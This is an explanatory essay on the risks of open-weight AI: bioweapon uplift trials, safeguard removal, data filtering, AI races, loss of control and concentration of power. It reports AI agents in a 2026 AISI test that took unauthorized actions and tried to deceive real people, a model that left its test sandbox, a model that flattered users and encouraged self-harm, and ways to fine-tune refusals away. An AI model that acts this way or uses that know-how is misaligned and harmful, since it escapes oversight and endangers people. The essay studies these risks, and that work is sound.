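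Other SecureBio scientists go further. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that inexperience does not reliably prevent misuse, because the simplest forms require only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this view limited support. Most participants with models learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult without a teacher, but very few completed the whole sequence.

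Current models also have trouble deciding what to do next in unfamiliar research. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records of real experiments in drug discovery and genomics, and compared their choices of next step with the laboratory's. Over 20 tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met only about 40% of the criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the necessary knowledge but had failed to apply it. This weakness matters more for inventing a new weapon than for copying a known one, because following an established procedure requires fewer such decisions.

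### Why each view can cite the same trial

The results of the trial by Hong and colleagues are consistent with AI having given no help and with it having more than doubled the success rate, so skeptics and people with the high-risk view can both cite the trial accurately.

| Finding | Skeptical reading | High-risk reading |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2% of the model group and 6.6% of the internet group finished the core tasks | AI gave novices no measurable help with the whole process | Too few people finished for the trial to detect even a doubling |
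| About 1.4 times the success rate on a typical task (0.74–2.62) | The effect is small and may be zero | The effect may be large, and a small increase matters when one success could kill millions |
| Models often gave wrong advice | Novices can't rely on models or spot their errors | Newer models make fewer errors, so the result is out of date |
| Participants rated YouTube above any model | The difficulty lies in practical skill | Practical skill can come from free videos |

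The skeptical reading is stronger for the models in the trial. Their safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were switched off, so filtering does not explain the weak result. The high-risk reading is stronger as a forecast, because the two main reasons for the models' poor performance, wrong advice and unskilled users, can both change. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

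The trial also made some things easier than in reality. Participants received a fully equipped laboratory and most of their materials, and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. But they could not hire an expert, study at home or continue after eight weeks.

A moderate would conclude that developers should run such trials regularly, with new models and more participants. A test on a computer may exaggerate what a novice can do, and a laboratory trial may be out of date by the time its results appear, since Hong and colleagues published six months after their last session.

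### What developers report about their strongest models

Developers of closed models have become less confident that their models are harmless in this respect. Zhang and colleagues recount that in Anthropic's own trials, Claude Opus 4 gave novices notable help with planning how to acquire a biological weapon. This contributed to the company's decision in 2025 to release the model under stricter safeguards. In February 2026, according to Zhang's taxonomy of threat actors, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would assist "moderately-resourced state programs" with weapons of mass destruction. The company added that it might soon be difficult or impossible to rule out that a model had reached its next capability threshold.

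Failing to rule something out is much weaker than observing it. But the trials measured help for novices, while the state programs in the second statement already employ scientists. A model that is of little use to a beginner, who can't judge its answers, could still save a trained team months of work, which the trials didn't measure.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked several attempts by people who may have wanted to turn pathogens into weapons. Enikos, summarizing a *New York Times* analysis in Greek, reports that some of the requests appeared to come from state laboratories abroad. Anthropic could block the attempts only because the requests went through its own service. In the same analysis, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, calls the net effect of today's chatbots on biological risk relatively limited.

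The Irish Times quotes a more worried forecast from Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, who coauthored the computer-based study of novices. He expects biology to have its own version of the alarm over Mythos, and possibly "a real societal-scale bioweapon incident in the next year". His forecast is hard to compare with Endy's judgment because he gives no probability and Endy's judgment concerns present risk.

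Endy is more concerned about models trained directly on DNA than about chatbots. In August 2026, Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that such models had designed 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. These models can be relatively small, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, so hardware costs would be less of an obstacle than they are for the largest open language models, which many people can't afford to run.

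A design still has to be turned into physical material. Homeland Security Newswire notes that suppliers of synthetic DNA can check orders and customers whichever model produced the design, and that the United States imposed new rules on such orders in autumn 2026. Skeptics prefer such barriers because they don't depend on controlling AI. RAND instead advises combining them with restricted access to models and detection of misuse, because no single safeguard can stop every attempt. Britain has founded an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, partly to speed up work on medicines and vaccines.

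### Why trained refusals offer little protection

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. The later training that teaches it to refuse changes how it responds but leaves most of that knowledge in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that compares such training to a wrapper around abilities the model still has. Anyone with the weights can recover those abilities with a little more training.

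A developer can publish filters along with the weights, but the user decides whether to run them.

OpenAI found that refusals offered little protection when it tested gpt-oss before releasing the open-weight model in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained a copy to comply with unsafe requests. The copy's refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its scores on general tests held up.

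Most users would not need to remove a model's safeguards themselves. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models with their guardrails deliberately removed, including hundreds based on gpt-oss. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that the largest models are expensive to retrain, so at first only well-funded groups can modify them. But one group can share its modified copy with everyone else. The framework also warns that fine-tuning a model for harmless purposes can accidentally weaken its refusals.

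Researchers have tried to build stronger refusals and to make finished models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that other researchers had consistently undone such protections within several hundred training steps, often far fewer. A step is one small adjustment of the weights, and pretraining takes a great many. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, think that enough retraining can undo the safeguards of any model. On their account, tamper resistance can only make misuse harder, so the useful measure of a safeguard is how much time, skill and money an attacker needs to undo it.

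### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford removed text about dangerous biology from the data before training began. A program first searched every document for listed keywords and flagged fewer than 10% of the documents. In one version, a small language model then reviewed the flagged documents and removed only those that seemed dangerous, to keep ordinary biology in the data. A stricter version removed every flagged document. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

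O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters each, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. They tested the models with harmless questions on subjects close to the dangerous ones. The filtered models did poorly on these questions but matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. Even after 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about the missing subjects, they still did much worse on those subjects than the unfiltered model. Protections added to models after training had withstood less than a tenth as much retraining.

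That is a large improvement, though a more determined attacker might still succeed. The original training used 550 billion tokens, and the longest attack in the study used about 1/1,800 as many.

Filtering fails when the user supplies the missing information. A filtered model can still answer questions about a document it is given, and it can find documents with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reduced this problem by adding another kind of safeguard after training, but no combination they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it documents.

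OpenAI got a less encouraging result. Before training gpt-oss, it filtered out some dangerous material and roughly halved several collections of biology text. Wallace and colleagues found no clear difference between the model's biology scores and those of o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the halving. The two results are compatible, because a model may learn a fact just as well from half as many documents about it, and O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all of them. The OpenAI comparison was also less controlled, since the two models differed in other ways.

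Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when the developer removes a whole scientific field. It works poorly for narrow topics and for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. They leave open whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need stricter filters. A capable model might infer some of the missing knowledge from harmless text.

Removing a whole field such as virology from a model makes it safer in a terrorist's hands but also less useful to a hospital. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, told The Irish Times that the information someone needs for a bioweapon is also what someone needs for an antidote or a vaccine.

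Outsiders also can't easily check what a company has filtered. Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI and worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the large AI companies could afford this kind of filtering but are too secretive about their training data for anyone to know whether they do it.

Modular training is meant to make a model safer while keeping it useful. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a method called GRAM, developed at the research company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. GRAM adds a separate group of artificial neurons, called a module, for each sensitive field. The model learns from ordinary text in the usual way. Anthropic explains that when the model trains on virology text, it can use its general knowledge to make predictions, but only the virology module learns from the text. The developer can later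 delete that module, which removes most of the virology knowledge.

A developer could therefore train one model, publish the weights without the virology module, and offer the complete version to vetted laboratories through a closed service. Doing the same with filtering would require two training runs, which is very expensive for a large model.

Roland and colleagues tested the method, GRAM, on models of up to 5 billion parameters. In one experiment they gave a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialized code. Deleting a module removed nearly as much ability as never training on the subject, and the ability did not readily return when the researchers retrained the model on text from that field. A method for erasing knowledge from a finished model failed the same test almost completely. GRAM also did better than filtering when half the training text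 had no subject label, as often happens with real data.

These results are preliminary, and Anthropic has not used the method in its products. Kimi K3.1 Pro is more than 500 times as large as the biggest model in the study. The experiments measured how well models predict text about a subject, not how much they could help an attacker. Roland and colleagues don't yet know how to turn such a model into an assistant that follows instructions. A model without its virology module could presumably still read virology papers that a user gave it, as the filtered models could.

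### Testing a deliberately worsened copy

Since no safeguard is reliable, a developer can assume that someone will remove them all and test what the model could do then. At OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues did this with gpt-oss by making a copy as dangerous as they could. They removed its refusals and trained it further in biology and, separately, in hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialized data and millions of dollars for computing, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI did not release the modified copy.

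OpenAI classifies a model as "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The worsened copy of gpt-oss scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that had not reached this level, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and it led by one point on the other. In outside tests by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions. OpenAI's safety advisory group reviewed the results and concluded that the model did not reach the "High" level, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

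The researchers also assessed marginal risk by comparing gpt-oss with open models that were already available. On most biology tests, at least one of them scored about as well. The copy of gpt-oss that OpenAI had trained to be more dangerous generally did slightly better, beating DeepSeek's R1 by 3 to 5 points on the SecureBio tests. But OpenAI had not given the other models the same training, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much risk gpt-oss added.

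This is better evidence than testing the model as released, since attackers can modify it. But the test covers only what OpenAI's researchers could achieve in 2025, and a company has an interest in passing its own test. Petropoulos and colleagues object that OpenAI used its own standard without outside oversight, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

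The favorable result also depended on gpt-oss being fairly weak. In July 2025, OpenAI had already treated a stronger closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology as a precaution. An open model of that strength would probably have failed the test, because OpenAI could not have argued that the model lacked the dangerous capability. It would have had to argue that the safeguards would hold, even though its own experiment had removed one of them.

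The lag between open and closed models may also be short in biology. OpenAI released gpt-oss less than four months after o3. One pair of models from the same company is weak evidence for a general estimate, but it gives no reason to think that open models are unusually far behind in biology.

### What reliable safeguards would change

Safeguards that survived release would change moderates' verdict more than anyone else's, because moderates judge a model by what it can do after strangers have modified it. Without such safeguards, they have to reject an entire model if it could help someone make a biological weapon. Programmers, translators and schools would then lose access to its weights because of knowledge they would never use. If the developer could permanently remove that knowledge, a moderate could approve releasing the rest of the model.

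Removing virology knowledge from a model does nothing to prevent loss of control, which is the main worry of people with the high-risk view. They would also want a safeguard to withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet. Skeptics mostly favor open release already. Some might welcome an inexpensive safeguard, but others would object to companies deciding which parts of biology the public may study with an open model.

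Moderates would need stronger evidence than the current experiments provide. Researchers would have to show that the safeguard works in a model as large as today's leading ones, and that it holds when well-funded outside testers both retrain the model and supply it with documents. Developers would also need a margin for error. The Chinese open-weight developer Z.ai and the safety organization Concordia AI accept in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that open models need more cautious capability limits than closed ones.

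A safeguard in one model also achieves little if another developer publishes an equally capable model without it. And filtering may protect less as models improve. A weak model that has never learned virology can't do much with a scientific paper, but a stronger one may understand the paper well enough to fill in what its developer left out of the training data.

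## Loss of control, racing and safety research

People with the high-risk view would object to publishing a sufficiently capable model even if everyone who downloaded it meant well, because the model might act against its users' intentions. They also worry that open releases intensify competition between developers and leave less time for safety work. Supporters of open release reply that safety researchers need weights to study.

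### The argument that needs no criminals

Suppose a developer publishes a model that can work alone for weeks, write software and rent computers, but that has learned goals in training that nobody intended. Thousands of companies and hobbyists run it. Each can switch off their own copy, but nobody can switch off all the copies, and the developer can't correct them when it discovers the fault.

The developer of a closed model can withdraw it if problems emerge after release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then went back to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the company's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month and which OpenAI had no way to withdraw.

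The 2025 essay *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* points out that most research on controlling AI systems assumes that whoever runs a system takes basic precautions, such as watching for signs of deception. A large company usually has the money and the motive to do that, even when racing a rival, but nobody can assume the same of everyone who downloads a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that users can build the weights into an autonomous agent, combine them with other models and pass on the result, all without the developer's knowledge.

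The number of users matters because even one failure might be disastrous. Suppose 10,000 organizations run the model, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of losing control of it. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. For five closed developers, each a hundred times as likely to fail as one of these organizations, it would be about 5%. In practice the failures would not be independent, since every copy has the same weights. If each organization's risk stayed the same, a shared flaw would make years without any failure more common, but could also make many copies fail in the same year.

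The argument has five premises:

1. Someone will build a model able to escape human control and do lasting damage. Skeptics such as LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor reject or doubt this.
2. The model, or a retrained version of it, will pursue goals that people did not intend. Skeptics doubt this too. Fine-tuning easily removes refusals, but a model that obeys every request is dangerous because of its users, not because it has goals of its own.
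3. A developer will publish the weights, either before anyone recognizes the danger or in spite of it. Many safety researchers expect developers or governments to stop in time.
4. Some of the people who run the model will take no precautions. There is little dispute about this, although expensive hardware limits how many people can run the largest models.
5. Nobody will be able to contain the damage after the first failure. This is the premise that Scott Alexander disputes.

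Some supporters of openness expect the many AI systems in an open world to keep one another in check, which would also undermine the fifth premise. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Bostrom replied that competing AI systems need not act in humans' interest, just as competition among modern humans did little for the other human species that once lived alongside them. AI systems built from the same template may also share the same control flaw, and openness encourages developers to use the same template. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes a present-day version of this worry, in which a few open models underlie a large share of applications and a flaw such as the ability to fool monitoring could make many of those applications fail at once.

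### Whether closed weights would solve the problem

Alexander's first reply, on Astral Codex Ten, is that nobody currently knows how to align AI, so the large companies have no safe situation for hobbyists to spoil. He is right that a closed model can be misaligned too, but its developer can still switch it off or retrain it. That is a large advantage, provided the developer notices the problem and is willing to act.

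His second reply assumes that the large companies do learn to align their models. He puts their lead over the best open-weight model at about six months. He expects aligned closed models to use that time to warn people about the danger from open ones, prepare for it and plan a response. He thinks these models would keep their advantage afterward.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) gives this reply some support. It simulated how AI releases affect the contest over software flaws. In the simulation, public release led to a race in which both sides had to keep improving just to keep their positions. A temporary capability gap made people better off, and the protection came from the size of the gap rather than the level of capability everyone shared. However, the simulation used estimates of each model's capabilities instead of measurements, and preventing a takeover may be very different from fixing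 software.

*We Have No Plan* reports much the same reply from safety researchers in August 2024 and raises four objections to it. A company that found signs of danger might not tell anyone. Researchers don't agree on what evidence would count as a serious warning. Even if most companies stopped publishing weights, the risk would be nearly the same if one continued. Governments have not committed to stopping such a company.

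The first objection weakened in 2026, when several large companies disclosed that their models had broken out of tests. The second still holds for open models, since the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to them. Weights can also leak even if a company decides not to publish them. In 2023, Meta shared a model's weights only with approved researchers, and within a week someone had posted them on the message board 4chan.

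In *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a follow-up, the same essayist argues that nearly all the defenses proposed in an essay by Amodei assume that bad actors don't have the weights. If so, the months of warning would have to be used to build defenses that work outside the model, which often take longer.

Alexander's lead-time reply has another weakness, given his own views. He expects a superintelligent AI to hide its intentions until it is ready to act. If the strongest closed model did that, the six months would pass without a warning. But the takeover would then probably start inside a company's data center, and a ban on open weights would not have prevented it. If the strongest closed models are aligned, they can help people defend themselves against open ones. Open weights therefore add most to the risk of a takeover when the leading companies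 have learned to align their models, another developer publishes a powerful model without using those methods, and a few months is too little time to prepare.

### What happened in 2026

The serious incidents of 2026 came mostly from closed models. The best known is the breach of Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. AISI's *Incident Report* describes another, which took place in July during one of the institute's own hacking tests. In 10 of 122 runs, AI agents took unauthorized actions against real people or organizations, including attempts to deceive them. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute found no resulting harm and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

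AISI attributes the behavior partly to its own setup. It had given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and in some runs misdescribed the task so that it seemed impossible without going beyond the rules. It also stresses that the agents did not escape from their test environment.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model, did leave a test environment that summer, but AISI was not running the test. The American company Frontier Security ran it independently using free AISI software, and AISI blames the way the company configured that software (Insurance Journal, 2026). Ding and Anderson's description of the environment as AISI's is therefore misleading. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reports that the settings allowed some outside connections, so K3 used an opening that already existed. AISI tested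 K3's hacking skills in a separate evaluation with its American counterpart (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

These incidents show that keeping a model's weights private doesn't keep the model under control, but not that open models are safer. The large companies have the most capable models, give them the hardest tasks and keep records of what they do, while a hobbyist whose agent misbehaves may never notice or report it. In AISI's test, the five other models took none of the unauthorized actions in 44 combined runs, possibly because such behavior becomes more common as models become more capable. If so, open models could start behaving the same way within months, and their developers would not be able to stop every run within an hour.

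The programmer who blogs as antirez believes, in line with the high-risk view, that AI could cause human extinction, including by escaping its makers' control. He departs from that view in writing that "the danger is not in open models". He worries more about a few chief executives who, in his view, lack the background and legitimacy for their position.

### How openness can tighten a race

A developer that is well ahead of its rivals can delay a model to work on safety without losing its lead. Bostrom gives the example of a control method that takes six months to design and test after the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a one-year lead can do that work and still be first, but one with a two-month lead has to either skip the method or fall behind. Safety measures can also slow a system down. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with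 a large lead can use the safe one and stay ahead.

Openness shrinks leads because rivals don't have to repeat the same discoveries. It also increases the number of developers near the front, which makes it more likely that at least one will proceed without adequate safeguards. Bostrom considers this a greater concern than faster overall progress, which he expects small increases in openness to affect modestly at most. By openness he mainly meant publishing code, algorithms and scientific ideas. Weights reveal less about how to train the next model, so his argument applies less strongly to releasing weights alone than to releasing them along with the developer's methods.

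*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

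A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, for example, the leader's safety level is 0.5. The second team could overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.1, which would give it an expected value of about 0.1. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.1 to the second team, because the leader has a 0.5 chance of success and the second team values that success at 0.2. If the leader took any more precautions, the second team would do better by overtaking it. If the lead falls to 0.2, the leader's safety level falls to 0.25, and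 the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%.

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they tend to reduce the gap between the best two. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. However, extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking.

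There is less evidence about how real people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 participants in a game in which safe development moved a player forward by 1 step per round and unsafe development by 1.5. Unsafe choices also raised the player's risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that players would behave more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference.

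The researchers also looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players more often chose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also chose it more often than those who were ahead, but this result was borderline and depended on how the researchers analyzed the data. Even if it holds, an open-weight release could have opposing effects. It could make the leader less careful by reducing its lead, and make the companies behind it more careful by helping them catch up.

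### Whether a follower's release speeds up the leader

Most strong open-weight models come from companies behind the frontier. Defenders of these releases can argue that leading companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic learn little from models weaker than their own, so publishing those models doesn't speed up the leaders' work.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports this. In it, the leader's safety level depends on how far ahead it is of the second team. If the leader publishes everything it has, it loses its lead and stops taking precautions. If the second team publishes, the third and fourth can catch up with it, but the leader stays just as far ahead. In this model, a release by the leader is therefore much more dangerous than a release by a follower.

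The difference narrows over time, because a company that starts from published weights may improve on them and overtake the company that released them. Alexander thinks people can use open models but not improve on them, though AI may be changing that. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) describes PostTrainBench, a test of how well AI systems can improve an open-weight model by training it further. A system from the startup Intology beat the human baseline using more than 4,000 hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 chip. It trained small models further and did not build a frontier model from scratch, so it doesn't let an ordinary user compete with OpenAI.

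Leaders also learn from followers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), closed developers frequently adopt techniques first developed on open-weight models. This weakens the claim that followers' releases don't affect the leader's speed, although the effect could be small. Cheap open models may also slow the leader by taking customers and so reducing what it can spend on research, or speed it up by making it hurry to release something better.

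Another counterargument is that complete openness would end the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which each company gains from being first but bears only part of the danger its haste creates. If every company published its capabilities research immediately, none would gain an advantage by moving faster. Each company's discoveries would also advance all the others, so each would have to consider the full danger of its own work. In Gan's model, the companies would then slow to the pace they would have chosen together.

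In his main example, three racing companies take 18 months to go from a model that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they choose the pace jointly, this takes 69 months and the chance is about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements, so the direction of the result is more useful than its size.

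Today's open-weight releases fall far short of this ideal. Gan notes that they come late, that companies keep some research private, and that foreign rivals benefit too. The leading companies publish neither their best weights nor their latest findings, so they still have an incentive to race. In Gan's model, each company races harder when it has more competitors. Partial openness could therefore make the race worse by bringing more companies close to the lead without removing that incentive.

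Published weights also don't provide the transparency that companies would need to slow down together. In Clark's summary of *Racing to Ruin*, two rival companies can stop developing AI before it causes a disaster. If they trust each other too little, both continue until it happens. With more trust, they can stop, but each needs to find out quickly whether the other has done so. A published model shows what a company could do some months ago, not what it is training now. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing may also make companies and governments more secretive. Open releases could therefore stop as the race intensifies.

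### What safety researchers gain

Researchers need a model's weights to study its internal calculations, because an ordinary service returns only the answers. They also need the weights to retrain the model freely and see which safeguards survive. However, this research doesn't always require public weights or one of the strongest models.

| Finding | Access the researchers had | Whether less would have sufficed |
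|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous text before training gives more durable protection than adding safeguards later (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) | Full control over training small models of their own | Small models were enough, but can't show what the largest ones need |
| Retraining removes gpt-oss's refusals with little loss of ability (Wallace and colleagues, 2025) | OpenAI's weights before release | Outsiders could have done this under supervision |
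| Versions of the open model Inkling retrained to comply gave no new help with weapons or hacking (Clark, 2026) | The developer's weights before release | Outsiders could have done this under supervision |
| Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards (several studies cited by Casper and colleagues) | In some studies, closed developers' own fine-tuning services | Supervised access was enough in those studies |
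| Agents tried to deceive real people without instructions to do so (AISI, 2026) | Closed models with some filters switched off | Supervised access was enough, but older models might not have shown it |
| Independent safety studies of DeepSeek-R1 (cited by Casper and colleagues, 2025) | Public weights | Older models could not have shown how one near the frontier behaved |

The studies of R1 are the best case for publishing strong models. People outside the leading laboratories, including researchers at Goodfire, a company that examines models' internal calculations, were able to study a model close to the frontier. A developer could in principle have allowed the same work on its own computers, but it would have chosen the researchers and could have ended their access if it disliked the results.

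AISI can test closed models with the filters off because developers treat it as a trusted partner. A graduate student or a critic of the developer is unlikely to get the same access. Published weights also let a second team repeat an experiment on the same model years later. Closed models benefit too, because their developers adopt risk-reduction methods that others worked out on open models.

Some of this knowledge also helps attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may be able to use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models. Bostrom argues that safety researchers already share much of their work, so a general increase in openness may speed up other AI research more than theirs. He favors openness about safety methods in particular, and letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans, all of which a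 developer can do without publishing its strongest model.

Thinking Machines, the developer of Inkling, has suggested releasing models in stages, first as a service, then with a fine-tuning service, and finally as weights. It had Apollo Research test Inkling for loss-of-control behavior before releasing it. Staged release would give safety researchers much of what they need before the public gets the weights. It would help less with studying a model's internal calculations, unless the developer also let outsiders inspect the model under supervision.

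Research on dangerous behavior that appears only in the most capable models is the hardest to replace. Researchers can't study this behavior in older weights, and publishing the newest weights would spread the model they are worried about. Someone with the high-risk view can therefore value this research highly and still oppose the release, provided that independent researchers can get supervised access without depending on the developer's goodwill.

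## Whether open weights prevent a concentration of power

Some people support open weights mainly because they fear a concentration of power, in which a few companies, governments or people gain control over others by controlling advanced AI. They may accept that published models help criminals, but think it would be worse if everyone needed permission from a few owners to use AI. The US government gave them an example in June 2026, when it barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models.

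### From access to power

If AI comes to do much of the work in offices, laboratories and armies, people who lose access to it will struggle to do that work. Whoever controls access can then demand something in return, as a country's only gas supplier can.

The owner of a closed model can keep records of what people ask it, withdraw it, and change how it answers. Anthropic did all three with its Fable 5 model within a month of the launch, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and its later post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, withdrew the model after the government's order, and brought it back with a stricter filter that blocked more harmless requests. Anthropic had safety or legal reasons each time, but its customers had no say in these decisions.

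A person who runs an open-weight model on their own machines avoids all of this. Supporters conclude that if many people run capable models themselves, nobody can threaten to cut off access for all of them.

It is harder to show that open weights would keep power dispersed. People may have a model that nobody can take away and still be much weaker than those who own more chips, use better models or can build the next one.

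### Protection against companies, governments and small groups

Open weights protect people most directly against companies. A customer who dislikes a company's rules can switch to an open model that is good enough, and having that alternative also helps hold down prices. Some critics worry more about the companies' ambitions than their prices. In DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026), Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, claims that Anthropic's people believe "they should be running the world."

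Competition between closed services gives less protection against a government, because one order can reach every company in a country. Suppose a customer uses three American services, and each has an independent 10% chance per year of cutting the customer off. The chance of losing all three in a year is only 0.1%. But if there is also a 5% chance that the US government orders all three to stop, the chance of losing them all rises to about 5.1%. Adding a downloaded model reduces that risk, while adding a fourth American service hardly changes it. The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, gives the example of Nicolas Guillou in its note *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to American digital services after the United States imposed sanctions on him.

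A small group could also use AI to take over a state. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in the 2025 paper *AI-Enabled Coups*. People who want to seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, many of whom may refuse. AI systems that could do these jobs would remove this obstacle.

In an interview with Wiblin, *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025), Davidson describes three routes to power. Plotters could turn an existing army's AI systems against the government, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or elected leaders could use AI to dismantle the checks on them. Developers could also train secret loyalties into a model, so that it appears to serve its users but obeys someone else when it matters.

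Open weights would help against some of these plots more than others. If a company used its private model to hack or manipulate its way to power, outsiders with a similar model could better detect and resist the attempt. They would have much less chance against a commander whose armed drones obey only him, because having a language model would not let them stop the drones. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends sharing the strongest systems with several independent institutions, which would prevent exclusive access without giving everyone the weights.

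Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has a broader proposal called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He wants to speed up technologies that make defense easier than attack, such as air filters and secure software, without giving central authorities more power. He argues that free societies tend to last longer where defense is easy. According to Unchained, his first essay on the idea, from 2023, gave the example of Switzerland, where mountains made regions hard to conquer and helped keep power local.

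In a second essay, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin argues that central control is a poor safeguard because the people in charge are often the source of the danger. He cites the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that COVID-19 spreads through the air. But he rejects decentralization that neglects defense. Where attack is easier than defense, he expects either a catastrophe or a self-appointed protector who takes permanent control. On this view, publishing a model that mainly helps attackers could concentrate power, since frightened people may accept emergency rule.

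### The restrictions of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted organizations for cyber defense. On Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a government order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff. It could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

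National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order behind the suspension the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later found that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If it is right, the order withdrew a closed model because of abilities that people could still get from a model they can download.

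The government also gained influence over Anthropic. In return for a more settled relationship, the company promised officials earlier access to its models, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for government research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Earlier that year, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

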